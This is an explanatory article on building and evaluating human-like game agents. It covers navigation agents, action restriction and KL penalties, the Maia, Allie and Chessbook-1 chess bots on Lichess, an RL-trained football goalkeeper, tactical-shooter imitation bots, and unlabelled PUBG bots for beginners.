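Finally, a short clip shows how an agent moves but very little of how it plans. The navigation clips averaged 8 seconds for the symbolic agent and 15 for the hybrid one. An agent could pass such a test and still defend the wrong base for an entire match. Tests inside a game can last longer. At the BotPrize competition, players judged opponents in the shooting game *Unreal Tournament*, and according to GamesBeat's *How Unreal Tournament bots passed the Turing test*, the winning bots convinced over half of their human opponents that they were human. However, Milani and colleagues point to earlier work in which the results were unreliable because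 some players concentrated on the game and others on the judging.

Automatic measures avoid some of these problems, but *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022) warns that simple ones, such as counts of collisions or detours, miss the finer details of human-likeness.

### Restricting actions or penalising unusual ones

MAQ keeps reward from producing odd movements by limiting what the agent can do. A KL penalty leaves every action available but discourages unusual ones. In the earlier example, people choose move A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the moves are worth 0, 0.1 and 0.3. We can add a strange move, D, that is worth 1 but that people choose only once in 10,000 times.

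| Agent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted to A, B and C, then trained only on reward | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 0.03% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 11% | 14% | 36% | 39% |
| Restricted to A, B and C, with a KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 18% | 24% | 59% | 0% |

The restriction rules out D no matter how valuable it is, but doesn't affect how often the agent uses the remaining moves. The penalty preserves some of the human mix of moves, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. MAQ's restriction is less strict than the one in the table, because the decoder may produce an odd movement in a situation unlike any in the recordings. An agent can also combine human-like stretches of play in an order no person would choose.

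The SAC and RLPD versions of MAQ have an incentive to vary their choices. This incentive is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a policy that uses every codebook entry equally often, so it does not favour the entries that people use most.

A restriction also makes the agent depend heavily on the recordings. RLPD with MAQ opened the door in 93% of attempts when it had the full training set, 48% with a random quarter of the recordings, and 3% with the quarter that had the lowest rewards. Committing to nine actions at a time could also cause trouble in a game with opponents, since the agent can't react until it has finished them.

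No one has compared MAQ or HiMAQ with a KL penalty towards a human clone on these tasks, so it is unclear which approach would be more convincing to judges. A developer could also use both, as the last row of the table shows. The codebook would exclude strange movements, and the penalty would keep the agent's choices among the remaining movements closer to the mix seen in human play.

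## Bots in public use on chess sites and in commercial games

The clips in these tests lasted only seconds, but a bot in public use must play whole games against whoever turns up. AlphaStar did this on Battle.net for a limited time, and some chess bots have done it for years.

### The Maia bots on Lichess

Since February 2020, three of the nine Maia networks have had public accounts on Lichess. Each network learned from players within a 100-point rating band, so we can compare the bot's rating with that band. Lichess keeps separate ratings for each speed of game. Blitz games usually give each player three to five minutes for the whole game, while rapid and classical games are slower.

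| Bot | Ratings of the players it copied | Bot's own rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | 1432 blitz, 1513 rapid, 1582 classical | Lichess, May 2024 |
| Maia 1500 | 1500–1599 | 1662 rapid | Lichess, June 2024 |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 1644 blitz | Lichess, June 2024 |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 1686 blitz | Lichess, April 2026 |

In 2024, Maia 1100's blitz rating was 233 points above the top of the rating band of the players it copied, and Maia 1900's was 256 points below the bottom of its band. The two bots were only 212 points apart, compared with 800 for those players.

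The Maia team expected Maia 1100 to play above its level. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing it to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. They wrote that every Maia bot plays above its level for this reason, but Maia 1900's rating falls short of its level. Jacob and colleagues had already noticed this shortfall, which probably comes from playing without search.

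Ratings from public games are an imperfect measure of a bot's strength, because people choose whether to play it and can learn to exploit it. But the ratings of Maia networks also bunch together when the networks play only one another. The developer of *ChessMamba v2*, a hobbyist chess engine, tested them in six pairings of 200 games each. The lowest and highest networks were labelled 800 rating points apart but differed by about 143 points in playing strength.

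### Matching the strength of human opponents

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports a test with people, which Jacob and colleagues' work on search lacked. The researchers put Maia and several versions of Allie on Lichess, where the bots played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. Maia used the network whose rating was closest to the opponent's, while most versions of Allie took the opponent's rating as an input. The researchers sorted the opponents into groups spanning 200 rating points and calculated how strongly each bot had performed against each group. A bot that matched its opponents perfectly would have no gap between its strength and theirs.

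| Bot | Average gap (Elo) | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie with a fixed amount of search | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Adaptive search makes more passes in positions where Allie predicts that a person would think for longer. Both search versions averaged 50 passes per move, so the adaptive version did better against strong players because of how it divided those passes among positions. Allie's estimates of who is winning also come only from human games. A bot trained by imitation can therefore reach expert strength without self-play, at least in blitz.

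Search made Allie slightly too strong for the weakest players, which fits Jacob and colleagues' finding that search helps least in predicting those players' moves. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* also tested a version of Allie set to a rating of 2500 that always played its most probable move. It performed at only 2260 against 2500-rated players, so removing the randomness from the imitation model's choices was not enough to match them.

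Each bot played about 1,500 games on average, or fewer than 200 per group if the games were spread evenly. With so few games, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 20 points. The differences between Allie with adaptive search and the versions without search are much larger than that.

These games also show that a single rating may describe a bot poorly. The Maia 1900 bot scored 12.5% against players rated above 2400, while a player with its Lichess rating of 1686 would be expected to score under 2%. Some of the strong players may have been careless against a bot, or Maia 1900 may be worse at punishing weak players than at resisting strong ones.

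Allie's thinking times on recorded games correlated with people's at 0.70. It chose to resign in 86% of the positions where people resigned and in only 0.1% of those where they played on. But players complained that it sometimes paused for a long time when there was only one reasonable move. They also noticed blunders late in the game, although Allie matches human moves more often there. All the players knew they were facing a bot, which may have influenced what they noticed.

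### Chessbook-1, Maia-3 and Allie 2.0

In October 2026, Marcus, the developer of the practice bot Chessbook-1, compared it with Maia-3 and Allie 2.0, the successor to Allie. The comparison, published in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026), graded each bot from 0 to 100 on five abilities. Marcus had an interest in the result and chose what to measure.

| | Chessbook-1 | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 |
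|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 199 million | 79 million | 5.6 billion |
| Predicting human moves | 96 | 85 | 99 |
| Matching human strength | 81 | 56 | 48 |
| Playing in time scrambles | 84 | 57 | 99 |
| Predicting thinking time | 98 | Not available | 73 |
| Predicting the winner | 97 | 80 | 99 |

The test positions came from Lichess games played in September 2026, after the training data for all three models ended. On 28,000 blitz positions without time scrambles, Allie 2.0 matched 57.5% of human moves, and Maia-3 and Chessbook-1 each matched 57.3%, a statistical tie. Versions of Stockfish limited to the player's rating matched only 24% to 40%. The three models were also close in the probabilities they gave to the moves people played. Marcus reports the geometric means of these probabilities, whose negative logarithms give cross-entropies of 1.28 for Allie 2.0, 1.29 for Maia-3 and 1.30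 for Chessbook-1.

The models differed more on a second set of 30,000 positions, drawn from rated games at every speed and with any amount of time left. Allie 2.0 was about a point ahead of the other two models at most ratings. Chessbook-1 and Maia-3 did equally well below a rating of 1800, but Chessbook-1 did better above it. Maia-3 was at a disadvantage here because its training data included only blitz games, without their time scrambles. It also doesn't take the clock as input, so it can't account for when a person is about to rush.

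The grades for matching strength put the bots in a very different order from the grades for predicting moves. Allie 2.0 ranks first for predicting moves but last for matching strength, and Marcus says its strength drifts at both low and high ratings. Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings, as the first Maia bots did.

Marcus gives an extreme example of how a good predictor can be a bad opponent. Suppose a model always gives the right move a probability of 95% and spreads the other 5% over strange blunders. It will blunder about twice in a game of 40 moves. If people always find the right move in those positions, that 5% does not lower the model's move-matching accuracy and adds only 0.05 to its cross-entropy. A difference of 0.02, about the size of the gap between Allie 2.0 and Chessbook-1, could therefore mean almost one more such blunder per game.

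Marcus describes Chessbook-1 as calibrated to play at the right strength at every rating. Marcus's previous model learned by predicting human moves. A developer could calibrate such a model by adjusting its move probabilities, adding search or training it further on game results, and each method could affect the bot's style differently. The bot's strength alone doesn't show which method produced it, so it is not evidence for adding reward or self-play to imitation.

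That earlier model also had a fault that move-prediction scores can miss. *Improving in chess is hard* (2025) reports that the model would ignore an available sacrifice for many moves, then suddenly play it after an unrelated quiet move. A person usually decides for or against a sacrifice and sticks to that decision until something changes. Marcus made the bot more consistent by marking the squares that pieces had recently visited.

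A bot's thinking time also needs to be consistent with its moves. Allie 2.0 predicts thinking time independently of the move it plays, so it could think for a long time and then make a move that people usually play immediately. Chessbook-1 takes into account the time it uses, which helps explain its higher grade for thinking time.

### A football goalkeeper trained on reward

Commercial game developers have to produce believable characters without using much computing power. In Electronic Arts' football game *EA SPORTS FC 25*, the hand-written program that positioned the goalkeeper was unrealistic and hard to maintain. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues replaced it with a network trained by reinforcement learning (*Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, 2025), and the company adopted the method for the series.

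The network did not learn from recorded human play or from games against copies of itself. It practised against the game's built-in players, starting with help from recordings of the old goalkeeper. A professional goalkeeper helped the researchers to design training situations and explained how a real keeper would act in them. From these conversations they wrote a reward with three parts:

- a reward for saving shots
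- a reward for staying near the middle line
- penalties for jittery movement.

Real goalkeepers have to conserve energy, but the agent never tires. The last two parts compensate for this difference, because a reward for saves alone would have encouraged the agent to move constantly to stop more shots.

In an automatic test of 2,000 shots, the new goalkeeper succeeded 73% of the time and the old one 66%. An experienced player also faced the two keepers in 400 short games without knowing which one was in goal. The new keeper saved 54% of shots and the old one 48%. That difference could be due to chance, even if each keeper had played all 400 games.

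The evidence that the new keeper is more human-like is weaker. The player called its movement "much more realistic" and said the keeper was more enjoyable to play with, and a professional goalkeeper praised the way it gained ground as a striker approached. Sestini and colleagues also cite a situation where it anticipated a shot while the old keeper waited. They did not compare its movements with recordings of human goalkeepers or ask judges to tell the two apart.

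The comments may partly reflect the new keeper's skill, since a goalkeeper that lets in easy shots looks unrealistic however it moves. Its movements were also noisier than the old keeper's, despite the penalties. Jerky movement was one of the main signs that gave agents away in the navigation tests.

Human judgement continued to shape the agent after the main training. When testers found a situation it handled badly, the researchers trained it further on that situation, mixing in its earlier experience. This raised its success rate in one situation from 28% to 78%, but after the researchers had retrained the agent twice more, the rate had fallen to 69%. In RLHF, human judgements determine the agent's reward, but here they determined what it practised.

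Sestini and colleagues believe that data from human players could help prepare the agent for a wider range of situations. But they had no clear way to separate the data by player type, a problem that also affects clones trained on all players' data together.

### Imitation in tactical shooters

Developers of shooting games have tried imitation instead. Researchers from the game-AI company modl.ai and Riot Games, the maker of *Valorant*, described one such project in Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues (2025), *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors*. They aimed to build teammates and opponents for a game in which small teams plan attacks and defend positions.

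In *Autonomous Agents for Complex Simulations*, Togelius and Saremi (2025) give two reasons for choosing imitation: writing the behaviour by hand takes too much labour, and reinforcement learning is "not very human-like". The second reason is too broad, because the reward-trained navigation agent built by Milani and colleagues did well with judges. Still, imitation can save developers from having to penalise unnatural habits one by one.

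*Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024) describes a similar project for *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, in which judges evaluated the bots. A small network, trained on recorded play, controls how the bots move around the map as a team. Earlier imitation bots for such games needed about 800 times as much computing power as a commercial game can spare, but this one runs within the limit.

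Human evaluators ranked the bot's movement as more human-like than that of the game's commercial bots and of bots that follow expert-written rules, giving it a TrueSkill rating 16% to 59% higher. Because the zero point of a TrueSkill scale is arbitrary, these percentages show only the order of the bots, and they don't show whether the evaluators could have told the bots from people.

### Opponents that beginners can beat

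In 2020 the developers of *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, in which dozens of players fight to be the last survivor, added computer-controlled opponents (bots) to some matches. Newcomers had been losing to experienced players, which drives beginners away, according to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026). The developers made the bots slightly weaker than the average person and did not label them, so players knew that a match contained bots but not which opponents were bots.

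Qili Wang, Zhechao Yang and Liangfei Qiu studied how players' behaviour changed after the bots arrived. According to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends*, players spent about 50% more time in the game, and team play rose by 28%. In their paper, *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, they found that the increases in playing time and teaming up with friends were larger among novices. The researchers think that winning more often gave people confidence in their ability and a stronger sense of responsibility towards teammates.

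The study uses a change in a real game, so it measures what people chose to do in their own time. The estimated size of the effect depends on how well the analysis separates the bots' influence from everything else that changed in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home.

These results concern the presence of beatable opponents rather than how developers made them, so they aren't evidence for cloning, RLHF or self-play. They suggest that people can value an opponent for giving them a chance to win, even if it isn't especially strong or an accurate copy of a human. Human-likeness may still have contributed, because beating an unlabelled bot can feel like beating a person only if the bot isn't obviously a bot. To measure that contribution, researchers would need to vary how human-like the bots were while keeping their strength constant.
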